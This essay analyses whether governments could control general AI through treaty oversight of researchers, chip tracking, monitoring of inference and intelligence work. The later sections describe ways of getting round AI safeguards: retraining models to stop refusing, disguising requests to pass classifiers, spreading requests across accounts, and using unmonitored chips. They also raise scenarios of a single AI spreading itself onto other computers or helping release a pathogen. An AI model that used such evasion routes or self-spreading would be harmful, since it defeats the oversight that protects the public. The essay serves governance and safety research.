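Some people who worry about AI would prefer the algorithm for general AI to be discovered early. Once discovered, it can run on every suitable chip already in the world, and the number of these chips and of their owners grows every year. A later discovery would therefore be harder to govern, and the AI could spread and improve faster. Byrnes sets out this argument, known as the compute or hardware overhang, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*.

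He answers that it is already too late. If one gaming card is enough, it makes little difference whether the world has many such cards or very many. He had in mind the RTX 4090, and had seen a figure of 130,000 sold within months of its release, most of them seemingly to individuals. His connectomics essay also lists cheaper chips among the things that will change with time, but gives them much less weight than the extra years for safety research.

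This reply depends on the gaming-card estimate. If training needs a rack of data-centre chips, a limited but growing number of groups can afford one, so delay does make control harder. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year in the early 2020s, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 64. Byrnes would still have a good case for delay, because extra chips are dangerous mainly if nobody knows how to make the AI safe, and he wants the time to solve that problem. Someone who expects little progress on safety has more reason to prefer an early discovery.

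### Campaigns against large language models

Byrnes also complains that people campaigning for a pause in AI talk mostly about large language models, so a researcher trying to invent something more powerful can honestly reply that he doesn't like language models either and claim to be on the same side. For example, the open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general, only a step back from ever-larger models. A laboratory working on a small brain-like system could have signed it and carried on. Flourish, which promises to use far less power than language models, could likewise appeal to people who object to data centres.

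Byrnes gives examples of researchers who describe their work in terms of safety, but cites no case in which a campaign has won them money or political support. The complaint is therefore plausible but unproven.

Byrnes also imagines how campaigners would answer him, and he has no real reply. They would say that they had warned about future AI in general for decades, but almost nobody listened, even among AI experts, until they could point to chatbots that people had seen for themselves. The simpler message then drowned out the more careful one.

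Some campaigns have since avoided the problem. A public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence by any method, and MIRI's draft treaty covers other paradigms as well as language models. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the first versions of a new method will probably be inefficient, so somebody will use a very large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming graphics card can train a superintelligence. If so, giant data centres are the right target for campaigners, whatever algorithm runs in them. Byrnes thinks a university group or start-up could find the method first and improve it on the machines it already has. He still thinks public education about the risks is worthwhile when it isn't centred on language models. He expects it to delay general AI only slightly, and values it more for the support it brings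 to safety research.

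## Could governments oversee the researchers instead of the chips?

A new learning algorithm may need very little hardware, but so far people have had to invent such algorithms. If only a few people can do that, governments could track them individually, which they could not do with the world's gaming computers. Tracking researchers would have a fair chance of exposing a large secret project that needed experienced language-model engineers. It would miss many of the people who might discover a brain-like algorithm, and it will become less useful in all cases as AI systems take over the research.

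### The argument for watching people

The argument has four premises: few people can advance the most capable AI, governments can identify them, inspectors can find out what these people are working on, and a covert project would fail without them. If all four hold, even a government would struggle to cheat. Barnett suggests a government could have trouble secretly recruiting top researchers because there are so few.

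MIRI's draft treaty relies on this reasoning in Article IX, which covers the enforcement of research restrictions. In their notes to the article, Scher and colleagues estimate the size of five groups.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers critical to the most advanced AI | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, plus one executive's estimate |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
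| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | None given |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI websites, students and programmers |

The executive was David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a leading model. The 5,000 figure is better supported. Published contributor lists range from 168 names for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and total 2,708. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count, so Scher and colleagues nearly doubled the total. For basic knowledge, they looked at the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew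 Ng's machine-learning course, and the world's roughly 47 million professional software developers. Scher later settled on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of how many people matter to frontier AI.

Whether oversight is practical depends on which group governments choose to oversee. Suppose inspectors interview everyone on their list twice a year, and each inspector can prepare and conduct 200 interviews a year. Governments would need 50 inspectors for the 5,000 company staff and 700 for the conference attendees, which is affordable, but 100,000 for ten million people with basic skills.

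### People missing from the estimates

The smaller estimates count people who know how to build large language models. Luan was thinking of people who could be trusted with an expensive training run, a skill that would matter much less if training took one rack of chips or a gaming card. Governments would then have to watch people who study how brains learn, or who invent learning rules and test them on toy problems. The annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience alone attracts more than 20,000 people, and few of them would be on a list of AI company staff. Inspectors could add them to the list, but would then have to ask thousands of scientists about theories that nobody yet knows how to rank by danger.

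The discoverer might also have no employer. Whitfield Diffie had left his job at Stanford's AI laboratory and was studying cryptography on his own when he thought of public-key encryption in 1975. A register of professional cryptographers would probably have left him out.

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a project with many researchers and AI chips, but they concede that work on an alternative paradigm "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Scher includes rogue academics and poorly funded researchers among the three main threats to a treaty, and thinks they will make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all. Most people with a radical theory of intelligence are wrong, but one researcher with a correct theory would be enough to produce brain-like AGI.

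### What Article IX would allow

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who used to do restricted research or now works in a neighbouring field. The researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct. Officials could also monitor these people's employment. A version of the article published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also covers their "whereabouts".

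Both measures start from a list of names. Scher expects a treaty to require high-risk individuals, as well as organisations, to declare themselves to inspectors. Former staff of AI companies would be easy to add from public records if they did not come forward, but a neuroscientist might not know that the rule applied to them.

Interviewing AI researchers has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the facilities they visit. Chemical inspectors can check the answers against tanks, invoices and samples, but there would be much less evidence to check if an AI researcher denied working on a new algorithm at home. Scher suggests more research on lie detection, though he notes that the science has not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak sign of deception could justify a closer look.

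Employment records would be most useful for spotting people who disappear. If thirty engineers left leading laboratories in the same year and none had a visible new job, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they went. One such departure would be much weaker evidence, since people also retire, fall ill or start companies they don't want to talk about.

For researchers who stay in risky jobs, Scher proposes monitoring software on their work computers, with inspectors overseeing it. Companies already use similar software to catch leaks. A stricter version would make researchers work in secure rooms without their phones. Neither would reveal what someone did in the evening on their own computer, which could be enough to train general AI if training took little compute.

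Article IX lets each country set its own penalties but requires them to be strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might even consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. With such penalties, mistakes would do great harm, and American investigations of scientists with ties to China have already led to wrongful prosecutions.

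### Paid work for Soviet weapons scientists

Governments can also pay experts to do other work. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia therefore agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The agreement took provisional effect in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* describes the purpose as keeping the scientists at home. A similar centre opened in Ukraine.

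The centres paid for civilian research on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. These figures come from GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an evaluation of both centres by the US Congress's auditors. By the end of 2000 the United States had funded 590 projects, which employed about 9,700 senior scientists. By March 2001 it had spent $133.9 million on projects, including equipment and junior staff's pay, which is less than $14,000 per senior scientist.

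The auditors also found large gaps. In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects, between 9% and 22% of the estimated 30,000 to 75,000 in the former Soviet Union. Three-quarters of the participants spent at most four and a half months of that year on the projects, and some spent only a few days. The agreements did not let auditors ask what the scientists did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the Americans had no access to their scientists.

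The National Research Council was more favourable in an earlier review, *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). It judged the centre a success and recommended American funding until at least 2003, but noted that most of the funded scientists still worked at weapons institutes and might be spending part of their time on weapons.

Nobody can say how many scientists would otherwise have sold their skills. The best evidence may be a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and Western grants made scientists significantly less likely to say so. The survey recorded only what scientists told an interviewer, but it suggests that a modest grant can change minds. The ISTC still operates, although Russia has left and the centre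 has moved to Kazakhstan. The ISTC's *Fact Sheet* puts its lifetime funding at more than $1.6 billion.

Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, more than the ISTC has received in three decades. That is still a small sum compared with what companies spend on AI, and the salaries could win over engineers whom a treaty had put out of work.

The Soviet case is less encouraging if training takes little compute. Keeping a bomb designer in Russia helped because it kept the designer's knowledge from Iran or Iraq. An AI researcher with a suitable algorithm could stay at home, collect the grant and train a dangerous system in the months the grant didn't cover. A researcher driven by curiosity about the brain might not even want the money.

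### China's travel restrictions

China already controls the movements of some AI researchers, though the evidence for the main restriction comes from anonymous sources. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Academics, civil servants and managers of state companies had faced such limits for years, according to Fortune's *China Restricts Travel for Top AI Talent* (2026), but applying them to private firms was new.

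In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some researchers and executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) adds in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, that this was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family.

The published law is narrower than the approval system that Bloomberg describes, and doesn't confirm that such a system exists. Under a regulation that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 宋 and 管 (2026), point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation creates no general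 duty to get approval before travelling.

China's new exit and entry rules make individual exit bans easier to justify. Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving in March, when Meta was trying to buy the company. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese export-control organisation, concludes that the new rules give such bans a clear legal basis. A Taiwanese official quoted in Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) complained that the rules also give officials more discretion. Separate rules in force since July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

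If the reports are right, a powerful state can identify important people at well-known companies and control where they travel. But China wants to keep these researchers' knowledge from the United States, and they still build AI at home. The restrictions don't show that a government could stop them from doing research, or find a researcher it had never heard of. The restrictions may also drive some talent away. Bloomberg's report, as quoted in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

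Barnett warns that tracking and interviewing researchers would fail if they moved to countries that refused to cooperate. A treaty could give other governments a reason to adopt the same policy. A travel ban could keep known experts within reach of inspectors, but it would not stop them from sending an algorithm abroad.

### When AI does the research

Oversight of people also assumes that human researchers will remain scarce and necessary, which was a safe assumption until recently. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's software in September, according to its securities filing.

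OpenAI instead measures the share of assigned tasks that its agents finish without help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

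People still decide what to work on and check the results, so these figures don't mean that a quarter or a half of the researchers are now unnecessary. In Epoch AI's November tests, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, which is a serious weakness in a search for a new kind of algorithm. So human experts are still worth watching, at least for now.

However, AI could quickly reduce the number of people a project needs. If AI could do 26% of the work in a covert project that would otherwise need 100 researchers, the project would still need 74 people, and someone would probably notice them. It would need ten people if AI could do 90% of the work, and only one if AI could do 99%. Those people would also need less expertise if AI supplied most of it, so inspectors would have to look for smaller groups while widening their list towards the tens of millions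 of people with basic skills.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Ten people using that much for 250 days a year would spend $6 million, far more than most hobbyists could afford. It is also uncertain how much adding AI labour would speed up research, because researchers, whether human or AI, may have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Scher notes that nobody has publicly settled how much this waiting slows frontier research. It would slow a search for brain-like algorithms less if each experiment ran on a small machine.

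### Back to chips and weights

An AI that does research has no employer, passport or career to lose, and its owner can copy it in minutes. Governments can't influence it with the threat of prison or the offer of a grant. Barnett therefore expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can automate their work. According to Scher, a covert project would then need only unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

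Scher proposes preventing anyone from building models with this ability. For example, a treaty could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and prohibit models that score too high on tests of AI research. But testers can't yet determine the most a model can do, and the models now in use at Anthropic and OpenAI already have much of this ability. Governments would have to prevent the weights of those models from being stolen or publicly released.

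While the best models run only on company servers, governments could also have companies check requests for signs of restricted AI research, as they already do for weapons work. Scher thinks people would have fewer legal and moral objections to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers, although users might disguise their requests.

A group that ran its own copy of a model would avoid this screening. The best openly available models are only months behind the leading ones, so a covert project may not have to steal one. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but according to Barnett, the finished model can run on only a few.

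## Would running general AI still take enough chips to monitor?

Even if small groups could train general AI on their own machines, governments could try to control the chips that run it. Their aim might be to stop anyone from running a general AI without permission, or only to limit how many copies run and how fast. Hardware limits work much better for restricting the number of copies than for preventing all unauthorised use. If one copy needs about as much computing as a human brain, a rack small enough to escape monitoring could run enough copies to form a research team, but running 100,000 copies would still require a large data centre.

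### Copies per chip

MIRI's draft treaty would let a group keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues define this as 15,824 trillion operations per second, or about 1.6 × 10^16. If one copy of a general AI thinking at human speed needs 10^15 operations per second, the 16 chips could run about 16 copies, and 100,000 chips could run about 100,000. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain. Byrnes prefers a figure of 10^14, which would allow ten times as many copies in each case.

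| Operations per second for one copy | One gaming card | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1 or 2 copies | 160 copies | 1 million copies |
| 10^15 | 1 copy at a sixth of human speed | 16 copies | 100,000 copies |
| 10^17 | 1 copy at 1/600 of human speed | 1 copy at a sixth of human speed | 1,000 copies |

These figures assume that the chips run at peak speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips running today's models reach 5% to 30% of their peak. At those rates, 16 H100s would run between one and five copies if each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s.

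Comparing computers with brains may also be the wrong way to estimate how many workers a set of chips could match. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in 2025, which comes to about 100,000 workers if each needs 10^15 operations per second. When Epoch instead compared the amount of text GPT-5 produced with the amount a person processes in a working day, it estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That estimate counts only tasks GPT-5 could already do.

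Matching the brain might also take far more than 10^17 operations per second. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, Carlsmith put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. At 10^21, even 100,000 H100s would run a single copy at a tenth of human speed, and a limit of 16 chips would make general AI useless to anyone outside a monitored facility.

Short of that extreme, too few operations per second would slow a general AI down without preventing it. Too little memory could be a harder limit. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a top gaming card of 2023 had 24. Byrnes estimates that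 an AI that had to store something for every synapse in the brain would need 10 to 100 terabytes, or the memory of 125 to 1,250 H100s. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who read a draft, thinks training would take around 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory it needs.

Byrnes has kept his main estimate despite these doubts. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level general AI at human speed, once the method had been widely known for about three years. By human-level, he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

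### Dangers that need one copy and dangers that need many

A cap on unmonitored clusters does little to prevent harm that one very capable AI could cause. Byrnes thinks one or a few AIs with von Neumann's ability could probably arrange for a new, deadly pandemic pathogen to be made and released. A single copy might also break into other people's computers and install itself there, so it would no longer be limited to its owner's 16 chips.

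Whether a small cluster could produce superintelligence depends on how much research that takes. A copy running day and night works about 8,800 hours a year and a person about 2,000, so 16 copies would do about 70 person-years of work in a year. If at most 30 person-years separate the first impressive system from superintelligence, as Byrnes guesses, 16 copies would need about five months, or somewhat longer because their experiments would have to share the same chips. If the gap is millions of person-years, as in *AI 2027*, 16 copies would need more than 14,000 years to do the first million, while 100,000 copies would need a little over two years. A cap of 16 chips would therefore be a strong safeguard if *AI 2027* is right about the amount of research, but would offer almost no protection if Byrnes is right.

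Other dangers require many chips. An AI could replace much of a country's workforce, or run thousands of companies, only if its owner had enough chips to run many copies. Byrnes also considers whether an AI could keep its power supply and chip factories going after wiping out humanity. It probably couldn't if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end chips, and it would then have a reason to keep people alive.

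Some hard intellectual work also takes many copies. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours. Sixteen agents would have needed more than six years to do the same amount of work.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that a single general AI that can replace one worker would pose minimal risk, while a million of them might form a collective superintelligence. This seems right about economic power, but it underestimates the harm one brilliant biologist with bad intentions could do.

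Some proposals cap the rate of computation directly. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting any AI system to 10^20 operations per second. Within that limit, 100,000 copies of an AI, each running at 10^15 operations per second, could work together as one system. Aguirre chose the limit to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent human-level AI that could badly disrupt society. He expects that better algorithms may require tighter caps or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

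A much lower cap, such as 16 chips, would at least keep unmonitored groups far behind the largest legal projects. Some people think relative strength is what matters, since responsible organisations with more AI could protect everyone else. Byrnes disagrees, because someone making a pathogen only needs to be good enough to succeed, and the large organisations might never mount a defence. The cap also applies to each group separately, so a thousand groups with 16 chips each could legally run 16,000 copies between them.

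General AI might start with fewer copies if it came from a brain-like method. A comment on *Counting AGIs* cites the writer Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year. That estimate extrapolates from language models, which take enormously more computation to train than to run. If a brain-like system learned for the equivalent of 20 years, the computers used to train it could run only 20 copies for a year. The commenter thought any period with so few copies might last a few months before the AIs were running on most of the world's computers.

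### If inference is expensive

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers a future in which running the best AI takes much more compute than it used to. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have improved many answers by letting a model reason for longer. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times more compute for inference can help as much as using three to ten times more for training, although the gains often level off after a few such tenfold increases.

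If most progress came from longer reasoning, each copy of a model would need more chips. A company that used 100 times more inference per task could run only 1% as many copies on the same hardware. The first human-level AI might cost more than a human employee, which would give officials and safety researchers time to study it before it changed the economy. Stealing a model's weights would also be less attractive, because the thief would still have to pay for inference. For the same reason, Ord thinks openly released weights would matter somewhat less.

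Some of the effects would make governance harder. Long training runs benefit from keeping chips in one place, but inference can easily be spread across many sites and suppliers. Ord therefore expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls below every threshold for the most powerful models, but it might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. A criminal who wanted a few answers about chemical weapons could afford to pay a lot for each one.

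The reassuring parts of Ord's analysis would not apply to a general AI that ran on one or two chips. Its weights would be extremely valuable to a thief, who could start using them at once. It would also undercut human wages from the start. Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that anyone could rent eight data-centre chips for less than $10 an hour. So even if his estimate is ten times too low, an AI as capable as John von Neumann would cost about $10 an hour to run.

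General AI that takes a lot of compute to run at first may later take less. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. A network suggested promising moves, and a search program used it thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves but took much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those better moves without the search, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the network could play at a professional level without search, though it was still much weaker than with it (a rating of 3,055 against 5,185).

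Ord was unsure whether this would work for language models and noted in 2025 that no laboratory had yet shown that it did. If it does work, a government that relies on the cost of inference to keep a dangerous ability rare could lose that protection when developers train the next model.

### Ways to monitor inference

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI while it is running. Ansari rates fifteen of them "currently deployable", meaning that they use technology major commercial providers already run. The rating doesn't mean a regulator could rely on the technology against someone determined to cheat.

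The table covers the measures most relevant to general AI. None of them currently reaches someone running a private copy on a gaming computer.

| Measure | Maturity in 2026 | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks, request logs and rate limits | In use at major providers | Spread requests over many accounts |
| Classifiers on prompts and outputs | In use at major providers | Disguise the request |
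| Approved-model lists | Proposed, with no robust way to test which models are safe | Use unmonitored chips |
| Hardware attestation | Available on some chips, 2 to 3 years from wider use with AI services | Use unmonitored chips |
| Re-running random samples | Research method | Hide the work on undeclared chips |
| Meters built into chips | No working prototype, perhaps 5 to 8 years from wide use | Use older chips |

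AI companies already tie each request to an account and keep a record of it. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though some customers can arrange for it to keep none. These practices are weaker than the identity checks banks make, and Ansari does not count them as full know-your-customer rules. Customer checks are harder to design for running AI than for training it, because a provider handles huge numbers of small, often automated requests instead of a few big customers.

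Rate limits are the closest thing to a cap on copies. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest standard tier allowed 4,000. Regulators could order companies to lower such limits without the need for new hardware.

**Approved-model lists.** Scher suggests allowing monitored chips to run only models that inspectors have approved. A list of banned models would be easier to write, but testers can't show that an unlisted model is unable to do restricted research. Developers could try to make a model safe enough to approve by filtering its training data, removing certain skills or training it to refuse, but none of these methods is robust. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record.

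Brain-like AGI would also be harder to inspect if it kept learning while in use. Inspectors can identify a fixed model by its weights, but a learning system's weights keep changing, so they would soon differ from the ones inspectors approved. Inspectors could approve only frozen copies, which would remove much of the system's value, or approve the learning algorithm without being able to predict what it would learn.

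A classifier is a smaller program that reads requests and answers and blocks those that break a rule. All four providers that Ansari examined use or offer classifiers. Amazon sells an adjustable filter, Anthropic applies its own on its servers, OpenAI gives developers a free checking service, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm. A regulator who required only "filtering" would therefore get four different levels of protection.

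Ansari judges classifiers adequate against unskilled users and operators, but not against moderately skilled people who run or retrain the model themselves. Retraining can stop a model from refusing requests. A separate classifier on the provider's server would still work unless the person who retrained the model also controlled the server. Scher expects that if companies also had to screen for restricted AI research, the main difficulty would be proving to foreign inspectors that the classifier had checked every request.

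Some chips can prove what software they are running, a feature called hardware attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. A protected part of the chip computes a short fingerprint of the loaded software, which can include the model's weights, and signs it with the key. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can then compare the fingerprint with that of an approved model without seeing the weights.

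*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes extending the fingerprint to filters and other settings, because an operator can change how a model behaves without touching its weights. It also proposes keeping a signed log of every change. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips already support protected computing, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered it through their ordinary AI services. A mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, but producing one for a leading model takes far too much computation, and Ansari puts practical use 5 to 10 years away.

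*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to check providers without special security hardware. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their design and the order in which they add the numbers. If the provider records details such as the type of chip, an inspector can repeat a calculation and expect every digit to match. The inspector would check a random sample of requests, which would take tens to hundreds of ordinary processors no matter how busy the service was. If a provider lied about 1% of its requests, a sample of 500 would have more than a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling can't uncover requests or chips that the provider never declared.

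Aguirre wants chips that stop working when they have used up a licensed amount of computation, and that can connect only to other chips on an approved list. He thinks current AI chips have the features needed for a first version. Ansari, whose earlier study covered hardware, is less optimistic. The H100 counts its operations, but engineers built the counters to find faults, and software can access them. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small licence-checking circuits across a chip and take up less than 1% of its area. Developing such built-in meters could take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use could take another four.

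A law could require meters in future gaming cards, but cards sold before the law would have none, and owners of the new cards would have strong reasons to disable them. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that disabled the limiter on one model, and by May 2022 miners had a program that bypassed it completely.

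### Efficient AI is harder to spot

Some monitoring tools look for patterns of computing that suggest a powerful model is running, without reading what people ask it. Ansari warns that better algorithms make these patterns smaller. If a new method gives the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a detector set for today's models will miss models that use it. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would also flag many more harmless programs.

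A brain-like system on a small computer might leave no pattern that monitors could use to detect it. A gaming card uses a few hundred watts whether it is rendering a game or running an AI, and 16 H100s use about 20 kilowatts, less than many small businesses. People could also split a larger model between computers in several places, as the volunteer network Petals already does with language models, so that each site handles only part of the work.

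Ansari also asks who each measure would stop. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against an unskilled user of a commercial service, but only three against a user with a state's resources. Against a state that runs the AI itself, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate. These ratings are Ansari's own judgement. A private group with its own copy of the AI has fewer resources than a state, but it avoids commercial providers in the same way.

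For AI on home computers, Ansari proposes going back to controlling the hardware. This would help little if the AI runs on machines that millions of people already own.

### Screening private conversations

Checking inference intrudes on people much more than checking training does. A training run belongs to a company, while a request to a chatbot might contain someone's medical worries, legal problems or political opinions. Ansari argues that screening these requests is more like communications surveillance than financial reporting, and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy laws would allow enough screening for effective enforcement.

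Even a very accurate classifier would flag many innocent people. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day in September 2025. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce 4 million false alarms a day.

Better design could reduce the intrusion. Scher wants automated checks to pass a conversation to a human reviewer only when necessary. A classifier could run inside the protected part of a chip and report only that someone had broken a rule, so inspectors would never see the other conversations. But someone would still decide what the classifier looks for, and Scher warns that a government could use such systems for political repression. Most of the people monitored would be ordinary customers of commercial services, since anyone with a private copy of the AI could avoid the screening.

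## Could intelligence agencies find a secret project and share the finding?

Intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data centre with 100,000 AI chips, but a project that needs only a rack of chips would be almost invisible to satellites. To find it, agencies would have to rely on informers, intercepted messages, payment records and careless publications. These methods have exposed secret weapons programmes, often many years after they began, but in 2003 they also supported the false finding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency that did find a real AI project would then have to convince other governments without revealing how it knew.

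### What is visible from outside

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the clearest outward sign of a large AI facility is its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this sign fades as facilities get smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Prospects of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large water-cooled plant | Good, and hiding it would be difficult |
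| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers | Mostly good, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | Much worse |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign |

A facility with 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling towers are unusually large for a building its size. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. With 1,000 chips, the owner can use the same long metal chillers that supermarkets and hotels use. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, and the units that cool them resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

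Electricity records have the same weakness. Computers running AI draw power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores and telephone exchanges. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But a 0.1-megawatt load would be hidden among millions of ordinary business customers in the United States alone.

The figure of 10,000 chips rests mainly on one test of researcher Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have sharper images and more analysts, so they may do better. But a government could hide a facility, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

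If training general AI takes only about as much compute as a human brain uses in 20 years, 100 H100s could finish it in six months, and satellites would be of little help in finding a cluster that small. MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters is lower, at 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis.

Governments could also look for chips through sales records. By Epoch AI's count, companies have produced 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and researchers using public information could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is more hopeful. In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about a proposed American-Chinese agreement on AI, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.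 But in *Additional research for Plan A*, it says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Even 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips. A covert project would struggle to gather that many in one place unnoticed, but they would be enough for almost 19,000 separate clusters of 16. Tracing chips therefore limits the size of the largest secret project much better than it limits the number of small ones.

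### Messages, money and purchases

If the machines are too small to find, agencies have to look for the people. According to Scher, they can watch researchers and organisations already known to be risky by intercepting communications, looking for payments for rented chips or new staff, and talking to people who know the researchers. To find unknown ones, they first have to work out who is likely to break the rules. Scher expects this to be harder than finding secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a noticeable physical presence, and the research needs relatively few chips.

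Purchases have often exposed nuclear programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The agency cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a building in the desert that inspectors later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor.

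A small AI project would not have to buy anything as revealing as barite. It might buy a server or a few graphics cards, as thousands of ordinary businesses do, and three people who agree to work together would not need to advertise for staff. Their messages might reveal more, but an agency would need either a reason to read them or the power to screen everyone's messages.

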